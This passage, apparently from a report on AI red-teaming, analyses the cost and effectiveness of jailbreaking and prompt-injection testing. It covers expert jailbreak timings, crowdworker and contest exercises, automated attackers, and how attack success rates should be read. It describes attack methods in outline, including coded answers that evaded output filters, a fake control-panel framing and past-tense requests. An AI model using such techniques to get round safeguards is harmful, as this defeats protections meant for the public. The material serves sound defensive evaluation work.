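They draw a parallel with image classifiers. Training classifiers on a fixed set of doctored pictures didn't protect them from new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the current version of the model throughout training helped, but only against the types of attack used. *MART* and the Gemini work move towards this approach, since their attackers keep searching while the target changes.

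Starting from the forbidden content instead of the attack can also give a broader repair. Training a filter on Anthropic's constitution gives it examples of what forbidden answers contain, so it may still block such an answer in plain words when the style of attack is unfamiliar. Coded answers got past the output filter, which fits this explanation because they disguised the content itself. The exchange filter then fixed a cause that many of these attacks shared, which was that the output filter checked only half of the conversation. It should therefore cover disguises nobody has tried yet, although the two serious vulnerabilities found in it show that it doesn't cover all of them.

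### Raising the attacker's cost

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue in Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that no system will ever be completely secure. Developers should therefore aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain, rather than try to eliminate every failure. Repeated rounds of breaking and fixing the system, they say, raise that cost.

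The adaptive attack results don't refute the argument that defences make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could hold, not how hard it was to break. Testing the argument requires measuring that difficulty, which the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, does by recording how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak.

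The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long an expert needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack still worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new attack. The institute links this roughly fortyfold increase to extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

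This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group. The two systems differed in many ways, and the institute reports only a single time measurement for each. Another expert or a luckier first idea could have changed either time. Much of the difference might also come from fixing the one well-known vulnerability. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

The 2026 figures cover a different kind of misuse, so they don't continue the earlier series. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Decoder describes a test of GPT-5.5 that also took six hours and produced a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute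 could not verify how well the final version held up.

With GPT-5.6 in July, there were several rounds of testing. OpenAI had used over 700,000 graphics-processor hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The institute nonetheless found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's account. OpenAI fixed the ones it heard about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

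These times probably understate how long an outsider would need. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some defences during testing. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack, and a live service might ban the novice's account during the attempt.

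### When a higher cost is enough

A jailbreak can also lower the quality of the answers the attacker gets. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two of the attacks that disguise requests and answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Someone without scientific training could not easily tell which answers were wrong.

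Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate how imperfect filters can still obstruct an attacker who needs many answers. Suppose building a weapon takes ten steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. It also overstates the protection filters give, because an attacker can ask again or look up a missing step elsewhere.

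However, a jailbreak has to be invented only once. If whoever finds it posts it online, other attackers can use it with almost no effort until the developer repairs the flaw. Breaking the institute's first system took 10 minutes because somebody else had already worked out the jailbreak. Seven hours is therefore the time the first attacker needs, and the faster the developer repairs the flaw, the fewer others can reuse the jailbreak.

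An attacker can also choose an easier target. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, reports that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Even within one model, a jailbreak can take about 10 minutes if the request falls outside the best-defended areas. Models with downloadable weights are easier still, because anyone can cheaply remove the training that makes them refuse, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies to patch them.

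In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, so its results compare the products better than the institute's two timings do, but they still can't show which safeguard made the difference. The models that withstood the testing did so only against the effort made in that test, and the institute had broken GPT-5.6 before its launch.

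If several models have the same capability, repairing one of them does little to make that capability harder to misuse. The repair is worth more when only one or two models have it. The UK AI Security Institute makes a modest version of this argument, that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widespread, giving everyone else time to prepare.

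Attacks can become easier as well as harder. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the hours an expert needs will become a poor measure of how hard an attack is.

The cost needed to deter an attacker also depends on what the attacker wants. At $300 an hour, an invented but plausible rate, seven hours of expert work would cost $2,100. That would deter someone who is merely curious, but not a fraud ring that could use the bank's lending rules to obtain even one $20,000 loan. The bank would therefore do better to remove the rules from the assistant's documents than to add seven hours to the work of extracting them.

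## What an exercise costs in skilled labour

People are involved in every step of the loop, even when programs write the attacks and score the answers. Developers rarely publish how much labour an exercise takes. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, found that no firm disclosed the full cost of an exercise. An exercise that Anthropic described in 2022 is still among the best documented.

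### 324 workers and 38,961 attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its models. It found 307 of them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 on Upwork, a site for freelancers. Anthropic did not know what specialist knowledge any of them had.

Each worker chatted with an assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the assistant gave two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Afterwards the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers were paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a task of five conversations, and could finish at least two tasks an hour. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, which Zhang and colleagues later used to train their automated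 attacker.

The conversations made up about 7,800 tasks, and the attacks took at most about 3,900 hours. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of the crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, which is about $1.50 per attack. They add that engineers' time and computing would raise the total at least tenfold.

About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, roughly 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also much better at attacking the model than others. Workers were paid by the task, which rewarded speed, and a few reused a template that asked for an insulting term beginning with a given letter, changing only the target and the letter. The dataset therefore contains fewer distinct attacks than its size suggests.

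Anthropic then had three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker on the five-point scale was low, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Reliable labels therefore need several readers, and having three people read every conversation in the dataset would have taken almost 117,000 readings.

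The workers attacked four types of model, in sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, without knowing which one they had:

| Type of model | How it worked | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation, no safety measure | Baseline |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About the same as the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | The model wrote 16 answers, and a second model chose the two least harmful | Highest overall, often because the answers were evasive |
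| Reinforcement learning | Training rewarded answers that the second model scored as harmless | Rose with the size of the model |

The result for reinforcement learning is weaker than it looks because it comes from the second model's harmlessness scores, which the training was designed to raise. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with model size. Differences between workers don't seem to explain the main results, which remained when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for each worker's ability.

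### What a contest buys

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) divides red teamers into hired experts, outsourced contractors, crowdworkers and unpaid volunteers. The thousands who signed up to attack models at DEF CON in 2023 were closest to volunteers. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues), which drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, found that such events help teach people how models fail but let the public judge only systems that companies have already built.

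Prize contests fall between volunteering and paid work. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The prizes came to $171,800, or about $2.80 per success.

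A second contest, on prompt injection, followed in late 2025. Participants had to hijack an agent and keep its final answer from revealing the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes over three weeks. The prizes totalled $40,000, or about $4.60 per success.

The prize money averages about $86 per participant in both contests. At $15 an hour, California's minimum wage in 2022, that would pay for less than six hours. The average participant in the first contest made about 900 attempts, which would take six hours at one every 24 seconds. Most people probably earned well under the minimum wage, and many must have earned nothing, since the prizes rewarded leaderboard positions and first successes. Contests are cheap for sponsors partly because participants do much of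 the work for free.

A contest also takes skilled labour on top of the prize money. For the first contest, the organisers built 44 simulated workplaces for the agents. Automated judges gave the first verdicts, and experts from the British and American government institutes decided the appeals that needed detailed review.

In the contests too, skill was concentrated in a few people. In the second, one participant wrote an entire group of 63 near-identical attacks, which presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote an entire group of attacks that worked in several scenarios. A contest may reach such people without the developer having to identify them first, but they may not enter, and the absence of one or two could make a model look considerably safer.

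Gray Swan now runs the contest regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, the website that hosts the contests, with a challenge offering $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes. The public Arena contains only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas, sometimes with models that have no safeguards, for vetted testers who have signed nondisclosure agreements.

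### What the published figures omit

Ofcom collected what it could find about several developers' exercises. It reports that 50 outside experts worked on GPT-4's, each for 10 to 40 hours over six months, or 500 to 2,000 hours in total. Ofcom writes that they were "apparently" paid about $100 an hour, which would put their fees between $50,000 and $200,000. The number of experts is also uncertain, since the Frontier Model Forum gives it as 41.

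| Exercise | People | Time or attempts | Pay or prizes | Missing from these figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, published 2022 | 324 crowdworkers | 38,961 attacks | At least $60,000 | Exact hours; a breakdown of staff and computing costs |
| GPT-4, before its 2023 release | 41 or 50 experts | 10–40 hours each | About $100 an hour | Number of attacks; OpenAI's own staff |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 350, including about 20 employees | – | – | Hours, attacks, pay |
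| Google's AI Red Team, typical exercise | – | 6 weeks to 3 months | – | People, hours, pay |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | Participants' hours; organisers' and judges' time |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 attempts | $40,000 | Participants' hours; organisers' time |
| Gray Swan, October 2026 | – | Three weeks | $300,000 | People, hours, attempts |

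These exercises can't be ranked by effort. The 350 people who tested Llama 2 may have worked for an afternoon or for months. The definition of an attempt also differs from row to row. In Anthropic's exercise it was a conversation, often of several turns, while in the second Gray Swan contest it was one planted text and the agent's response. Estimates of total hours, like the 4,720 for the people who attacked Anthropic's filters in 2024, would make comparison easier, although an expert's hour isn't equivalent to a beginner's.

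### Which skills are scarce

Getting a forbidden answer out of a model and recognising whether the answer is dangerous are separate skills. Non-specialists can have the first. Kahn reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers to attack its image-generating features. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's safety team who was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

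The second skill depends on training in the subject. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers had asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, and doubted that these workers could judge the replies. A crowdworker can see that a model has complied, but it takes a chemist to tell a working procedure from one that only sounds plausible. In biology, too, an answer may fail because of one wrong step that only someone with laboratory experience would notice.

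A lack of expertise also limits what people think of trying. Anthropic's models had learned partly from code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious software. They thought that security experts might have supplied some, or that the instructions could have mentioned the possibility. Anthropic's staff had also found that a model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the crowdworkers' data contained no attacks of this kind.

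Attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots, because the attacker has to understand the tools, files and web pages that an agent uses. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people both able and willing to test frontier models has shrunk as a result. His company's business is finding such people, so he has a reason to stress how rare they are. He also said that the community around the Arena, about 15,000 people at its height, has not shrunk, though keeping it together took a lot of work. He thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. If he is right, training could relieve this shortage fairly quickly, unlike a shortage of virologists.

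Language also limits who can do the work. The safety company ActiveFence had native speakers write or translate prompts in seven languages. According to Ofcom, ActiveFence's Bengali test for hate speech used the phrasing of Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists who are hostile to Hindus. A literal translation of an English insult would not have tested for this hatred, and a reader who didn't know the politics could have missed it in the reply.

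In July 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance to reach people with specialist knowledge. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team can match the subject knowledge, languages and regional understanding that many of the most serious risks call for. Through the alliance, Microsoft has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on their research. It is also building a network of specialists who can join its red team for work in their own fields.

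The gifts may train more researchers in the long run and keep them independent of Microsoft's products, but that independence also means there is no guarantee that anyone will test a particular model. The network could do that directly, but the announcement doesn't include the number of specialists who have joined, their pay or the size of the shortage that the alliance is meant to relieve.

In the UK, a company cannot legally hire anyone to test directly whether its model will produce sexual images of children, because making or possessing such images is a crime. Ofcom describes an indirect test proposed by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, in which testers check separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. A model that can do both could presumably produce the illegal images.

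### The strain on testers

Red-teamers spend their days provoking, reading and grading abusive or violent text. Zhang, Suh and colleagues list the risks as psychological distress, fatigue made worse by repetitive tasks, and an unequal burden on people from marginalised groups, whom organisers may expect to draw on their own experience of abuse. Their article is a commentary that bases much of its argument on the history of content moderation, which led to high staff turnover and class-action lawsuits. The comparison is reasonable because both jobs involve reading harmful material for hours, but it doesn't show how many red-teamers suffer harm.

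There is little direct evidence of how the work affects reviewers. Ganguli and colleagues asked the reviewers in Anthropic's exercise how it made them feel, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive". Some reviewers wrote that the tasks were fun.

These averages come from 49 responses by 15 people. Answering was optional, and anyone who found the work upsetting could skip conversations or stop, so the survey may have missed the people most upset by the work. The reviewers also had better conditions than most of the attackers. They all came from Upwork, earned at least $20 an hour regardless of how many conversations they read, and shared a chat channel with the researchers. They could also preview a conversation and skip it before reading it in full. The low scores may show that these protections worked, but there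 was no comparison group without them.

The people who wrote the attacks received warnings about the content and could choose their own topics. Anthropic advised them to take breaks and to alternate with less disturbing tasks. The specialists it consulted had recommended paying workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress. Anthropic paid the reviewers this way, but the Mechanical Turk workers still earned more if they completed more conversations.

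Strain can affect the results as well as the workers. One of Ofcom's interviewees said that red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. This is one person's impression, but organisers could test it with little extra work by mixing conversations with known labels into each reviewer's work and checking whether mistakes increase over time.

Snap's testing platform blurs explicit images until the tester chooses to see them. Zhang, Suh and colleagues suggest rendering disturbing images in an artistic style and training newcomers on gradually more severe material. They also want automation to support testers without taking away their judgement. They warn that automated systems in content moderation flagged harmless posts and left moderators with more to read. An automated judge that raises many false alarms could also add to a red team's workload.

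### A budget for a small expert exercise

Ofcom estimated the labour for a fictional social media service that tests a new chatbot for content about eating disorders. The service employs a specialist in AI, a specialist in this type of harm and ten technologists, who together work 143 days. Running the attacks takes only 55 of those days. Assembling the team, setting the scope and writing scenarios take 43, analysing the results takes 30, and writing the report takes 15.

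The bank's exercise would use different people. It planned for two security testers, a fraud investigator and a consumer-credit lawyer, who would spend two weeks attacking its customer-service assistant. The budget below combines that plan with Ofcom's estimates for everything except the attacks. It assumes eight-hour days and the $100 an hour that OpenAI's experts apparently received. The result is an illustration, not a market price:

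| Work | Person-days | Hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the team, setting the scope, writing scenarios | 43 | 344 | $34,400 |
| Attacking (four people, ten days each) | 40 | 320 | $32,000 |
| Analysing the results | 30 | 240 | $24,000 |
| Writing the report | 15 | 120 | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **128** | **1,024** | **$102,400** |

The total depends heavily on the hourly rate. It would be about $20,500 at the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid its Upwork freelancers, but the bank would be unlikely to find a consumer-credit lawyer at that price. At $200 an hour for specialists, it would be about $205,000. Ofcom assumes a first exercise in its estimates and expects the cost to fall with experience. A bank that already has a threat model and a team could avoid much of the cost in the first line.

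Ofcom left out the cost of any repairs and the cost of computing, which it expected to be minor for most services. The budget also omits both and covers only one round of attacks. If the bank repaired the assistant and had the same four people attack it again for two weeks, the attacks and the analysis would take another 560 hours and cost $56,000.

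## What automated testing costs and how it compares with people

If programs write the attacks and score the answers, the bank needs fewer hours from its testers but has to pay for computing. The bill has this form:

total cost = T + N × (a + t + j)

The total cost of automated testing is T + N(a + t + j), where T is the cost of training or designing the attacker beforehand and N is the number of attempts. Each attempt costs a for the attacking model to write it, t for the target to answer it and j for the judge to score the answer. Companies that rent out models charge for the amount of text going in and out. Someone who runs the models on rented graphics processors pays by the hour, even while the processors are idle.

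### Three published bills

AgenticRed, the system in which GPT-5 designs attack programs, ran for five days on three graphics processors, one each for the attacking model, the target and the judge. Yuan and colleagues put the cost at $500 to $1,000 at Amazon's 2025 rental prices, plus about $10 for GPT-5. They consider this an upper bound, because other people could use the same processors during the run.

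AutoRISE, Microsoft's coding agent, uses every model through an API, so it needs no processors of its own. Its two runs cost $115.85 and took about 15 hours. Most of the models used by PIMiner, the system described in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), are also billed by the amount of text. PIMiner writes prompt injections, picking a few strategies for each new attack from a library it keeps of those that have worked.

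| Item | AutoRISE, moderately defended targets | AutoRISE, well-defended targets | PIMiner, building the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and planning attacks | $0.70 | $2.57 | about $127 |
| Target's answers | $18.30 | $17.90 | about $20 |
| Judging | $22.01 | $54.04 | not listed |
| Measuring similarity of prompts | $0.06 | $0.28 | – |
| **Total** | **$41.07** | **$74.78** | **about $147** |

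Judging accounted for 54% of AutoRISE's cost in the first run and 72% in the second, because three models read every prompt and answer. Most of PIMiner's cost came from the attacker, Claude Opus 4.7, an expensive model that had to reread a long history before each attempt.

AutoRISE's cost breakdown doesn't list the coding agent, which also ran on a Claude Opus model and rewrote the attack program over 186 rounds. Gautam and colleagues also had to estimate the amount of text, and they used GPT-4o's prices for two newer models that had no public price. One of those models was a judge, so the cost of judging, the largest item, is also uncertain.

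Wang and colleagues put PIMiner's out-of-pocket cost at about $20, because a subscription covered the other $127. They compare this with attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which they estimate may need 10,000 answers from the target, at over $100 for a model like GPT-5. The $20 and $100 figures cover only the target's answers, so the comparison omits PIMiner's largest expense and the cost of training the other attackers.

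The three bills exclude the researchers' time and any human checking. Yuan and colleagues had five people each judge 200 answers. Gautam and colleagues tested their judges on 1,100 answers that people had labelled for earlier projects.

Checking the answers can easily cost more than the computing. AutoRISE's first run cost about three cents per attempt, so 10,000 attempts on the bank's assistant would cost roughly $300 at the same rate. If the judge flagged 500 of the answers and a specialist earning $100 an hour spent five minutes on each, that would add about $4,200.

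### What the same computing budget buys

Some attempts use much more computing than others, so Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, gave several automated attackers the same amount of computing, including any training. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, working as an agent in 949 scenarios such as summarising an article or managing a bank account. Their own system, AutoPI, needs no training. It can work through a list of 132 ways to write a prompt injection, or keep refining one attack already known to be strong.

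| Attacker | Processor-seconds per attempt, with training | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill (reinforcement learning) | at least 4.7 | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 0.6 | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 14.5 | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, working through the list | 0.6 | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |

The last column comes from a separate comparison in which the attackers trained in advance made more attempts than their equal share.

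Each PIMiner attempt took a lot of computation because its attacker wrote about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The attacker trained by reinforcement learning clearly outperformed PIMiner, even when the comparison included an estimated 78 processor-hours of training. This weakens the case that such attackers are the more expensive choice, but the 78 hours are a lower bound because the developers trained the attacker against paid commercial models and did not report what that cost.

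The training time per attempt also depends on how often people reuse the attacker. Here, training added about 2.9 seconds per attempt over roughly 100,000 attempts, but it would add only about 0.3 seconds over a million.

The system that broke the fewest scenarios found the most techniques that worked. If the bank wants to know how many kinds of attack would work on its assistant, that system might be better value than the one with the highest success rate. Damianakis and Psounis have an interest in this conclusion, since they built AutoPI to find many techniques.

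### People and programs on the same puzzles

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared automated attacks with manual ones. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website run by their company, Dreadnode. Most of the site's 30 challenges involved getting a language model to reveal a secret. Users could type into a chat window or send requests from a program. The site could verify solutions automatically, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

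About 2% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. They solved 69.5% with automation and 47.6% without it.

Each case in these percentages is one user's work on one challenge. Of about 6,600 cases, 347 involved automation. The paper gives 5.2% as the share of users who automated, but the figure matches the share of cases.

The paper's table suggests that people did not automate mainly the easier challenges. Weighting the manual success rates to match the challenges on which people used automation still gives an average of about 48%.

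Counting mixed approaches as automated doesn't explain the gap either. In 187 of the 347 cases, the user worked both by hand and with a program. Mulla and colleagues counted all of these as automated, so a success would count for automation even if the program failed and the user then solved the challenge by hand. Leaving out the mixed cases would widen the gap, because users solved 63.1% of them and 76.9% of the purely automated ones.

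The users chose their own methods, which is a more serious problem. Someone who writes a program to attack a language model probably knows more about such models than the average visitor and is probably more determined. Either difference could raise the success rate even if the program itself added nothing.

The labels also depended on the number of requests. Mulla and colleagues divided each user's attempts into sessions, then labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests and manual if it had ten or fewer. Someone who typed three prompts and gave up was therefore counted as a manual failure. They used a trained classifier and two language models to help sort the less obvious sessions. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, and more attempts mean more chances to succeed, whether a person or a program writes them.

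The study is good evidence that using a program to send many attempts often works. In one session, a program got a secret out of a database on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. But the study doesn't show whether a typical manual user would have solved 22 percentage points more challenges by switching to a program. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning similar people to each method and giving them equal time.

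Manual users were usually faster when they succeeded. One user got a secret on the 12th attempt by pretending to want a riddle. The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues call this a 5.2-fold difference, although their medians imply 7.7. They warn that few people would write a program for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, so the automated cases include more of the puzzles that take longer. The times also exclude any programming done before the first attempt.

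The times for individual challenges are less reliable. According to the text, automation was twice as fast as manual work on the "popcorn" challenge, but the table lists no manual solutions for it.

### Attempts, hours and dollars

Wang and colleagues compared PIMiner with human attackers per attempt, using scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, PIMiner's first attempt succeeded in six of 21 scenarios (28.6%), while the human average was 1.0%. But the sample is small, and PIMiner had already practised on this model with other scenarios from the contest. Its library also included a strategy designed for the model. The attempts are also not equivalent, because a contestant can send a quick variation just to see what happens, whereas PIMiner analyses its past results and drafts at length before each attempt.

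Hours are also hard to compare. AutoRISE would need fewer than 15 hours if it could send more requests at once, but its attacks would be no better. What a person can achieve in an hour depends on their skill, and contest organisers seldom know how many hours participants spent.

Automated testing looks far cheaper than human testing. AutoRISE cost seven cents per successful jailbreak in its first run and 29 cents in its second, while Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest paid about $2.80 in prizes per success. But these figures aren't directly comparable, because the contest's targets were agents with their own rules to break. The figures also leave out some costs. The prize money didn't cover most of the participants' work, and AutoRISE's figures exclude the cost of its coding agent and the people who built it.

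The successes also differ in value, because a developer who wants to repair the model learns much more from the first success with a technique than from the hundredth. In AutoRISE's second run, 97% of the successes came from two techniques. The run cost $74.78, or about $37 for each of the two. Published results rarely allow the same calculation for human testers, because someone would have to sort all their successes by technique.

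### When the target is more capable than the attacker

People may also find it harder to break models as they improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, 2025) studied this by having language models attack one another. They measured each model's general capability with MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, and retrained the attacking models not to refuse to take part.

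One study tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models with up to four kinds of attack, including PAIR and TAP. For each pair, it recorded the success rate of the best attack on 50 harmful requests, generally allowing up to 25 attempts per request. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a straight line to transformed success rates:

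logit(success rate) = k × gap + b, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The gap is the attacker's capability minus the target's, after the same transformation of their exam scores. The slope k describes how strongly the gap matters, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. Solving for the success rate gives an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(k × gap + b))

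Panfilov and colleagues forecast how people would do by assuming a human attacker who scores 89.8% on the exam and never improves. With invented values of k = 2 and b = 0, that attacker would succeed 83% of the time against a model scoring 80%, 49% against one scoring 90%, 18% against one scoring 95% and 3% against one scoring 98%.

No people took part in the study, so the forecast depends on whether an exam score can represent a human attacker. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and mathematics, which suggests that a skilled manipulator could do better than their overall score implies. People can also learn new tricks and use AI tools. Panfilov and colleagues note that people discovered several effective strategies, such as putting a request in the past tense, that automated methods did not produce on their own.

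Safety training complicates the result too. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their exam scores, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded them when fitting the overall trend for targets. More capable models also tend to be newer and may have had better safety training, so some of the effect attributed to capability could come from that training.

Results from 2026 fit the curve only partly. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests, attacks written by Qwen3.6-35B broke up to 68% of scenarios against the same model. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, which the researchers chose as a more robust target, the attacks broke only six of 97 scenarios, and the standard attack they started from had already broken four. The drop fits the curve if Haiku is the more capable model, but Haiku's safety training could also explain it.

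PIMiner's results fit the capability curve less well. Its attacker, Claude Opus 4.7, broke only one of 21 contest scenarios against the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 13 of 21 against GPT-5.1. A capability advantage evidently doesn't help much against some defences. However, PIMiner's attacks were prompt injections, and Panfilov and colleagues fitted their curve to jailbreaks.

AgenticRed did use jailbreaks, and its results seem to contradict the curve. Its most successful program, developed with the small open model Mixtral-8x7B as the attacker, succeeded on every request against GPT-5.1 and on 88% against GPT-5.2. But the program was designed by GPT-5, a much more capable model than Mixtral-8x7B. It also needed an average of 94 queries per success against GPT-5.1 and 221 against GPT-5.2, whereas Panfilov and colleagues allowed only 25 attempts.

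Human experts at the UK AI Security Institute were still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in July 2026, though they had special access that most attackers lack. The forecast for people is therefore much less certain than the trend among language models. That trend is a good reason to replace the attacking model in automated tests from time to time. If the bank kept the same attacker for years while its assistant improved, the success rate could fall simply because the attacker had fallen behind.

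### Paying again after every change

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. The developer may release a new version of the model, and the bank may change the assistant's standing instructions or give it a new tool. Any of these changes can introduce a new weakness or undo an earlier repair.

Rerunning old attacks is cheap. Gautam and colleagues put the cost of trying 200 saved prompts on another model at $1 to $3. Each prompt needs several tries, though. When they reran prompts that had worked, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, although nobody had fixed the models. If every prompt had a 29% chance of working, a tester would have to see one fail nine times in a row before the probability of that happening by chance fell below 5%.

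Old prompts can also stop working without the new model being safe. The prompts from AutoRISE's first run succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini but 3% on GPT-5.2. Damianakis and Psounis warn that a fixed benchmark increasingly measures "the staleness of its own templates". The bank needs a new search to find out what would work on the new model, and that takes more effort when the target is well defended. AutoRISE's second run began with the attack program that had done best in the first, and had no successes in its first four rounds. The agent needed about 100 rounds to find a new technique that worked.

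The judge also needs rechecking for each new version, because its error rates can change with the model it grades. If the specialist spent five minutes on each of 200 answers, each recheck would cost about $1,700.

Suppose the developer releases four versions a year. A search like AutoRISE's second run for each would cost the bank about $300 in total, and rechecking the judge would cost about $6,700. Having the four experts attack every version for two weeks and analyse the results would cost $224,000, at the $56,000 per round estimated earlier. The bank could instead use the experts only for changes that require a new threat model, such as letting customers upload letters.

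## What an attack success rate measures

Suppose a bank tests each new version of its assistant to see whether it is getting safer, and the attack success rate falls from 40% to 20%. Each rate measures only how often the attacks in that test succeeded. Whether the new version is safer also depends on attacks that nobody tried in either test.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often can't support the conclusions people draw about which model is safer or which attack is stronger. *Red Teaming*, a related workshop paper, goes further in its abstract and advises against comparing these rates across time, settings or systems in general.

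### The quantity behind the rate

An estimand is the true quantity that someone is trying to estimate. When a pollster asks 1,000 people how they will vote, the estimand is the share of all voters who will vote for a given candidate. For an attack success rate, the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues define this probability by a distribution of attack goals, a success criterion and the conditions of attack.

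The distribution of goals is the set of forbidden requests in scope and the weight each one gets. If most of the bank's test requests concern lending rules, the rate will mostly measure how well the assistant protects those rules.

The success criterion defines what counts as a failure by the model. It has to be relevant as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting every answer that contains the word "hibiscus" as a failure, a rule that anyone could apply without error but that has nothing to do with safety.

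An attack success rate depends on the conditions of the test, including the attacker's access, method and number of attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest one that red-teamers developed for this model succeeded 81%. Both rates may be accurate, but only the higher one measures how often an attack succeeds when the attacker has studied the model.

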